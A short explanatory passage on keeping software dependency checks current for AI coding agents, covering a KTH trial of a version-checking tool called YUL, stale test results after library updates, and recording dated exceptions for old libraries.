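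Repeating ordinary tasks can reveal gaps that the examples miss. In July 2026, KTH, the Swedish university where Sharma and colleagues work, ran 20 tasks with and without an earlier version of YUL. YUL corrected a version number in nine of them but ignored version ranges, so it accepted a range that limited the React library to version 18 when version 19 was current. The later study tested a version of YUL that also checks ranges. The July version also accepted files whenever it couldn't reach the registry, which is why the schedule includes a record of failed lookups.

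A test result can also go out of date. *EA-Graph and the Upstream Drift Problem* (2026) gives the example of an agent that confirms on Tuesday that its code works with a library. The library changes on Wednesday, but on Thursday the agent still treats the code as tested. The system should therefore save the versions of the model, library and rule involved with each result, and rerun the test when any of them changes.

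A team that keeps an old library because a customer still uses Java 7 should record the exception with a reason and an expiry date. After that date, the check should reject the old version unless the owner renews the exception.
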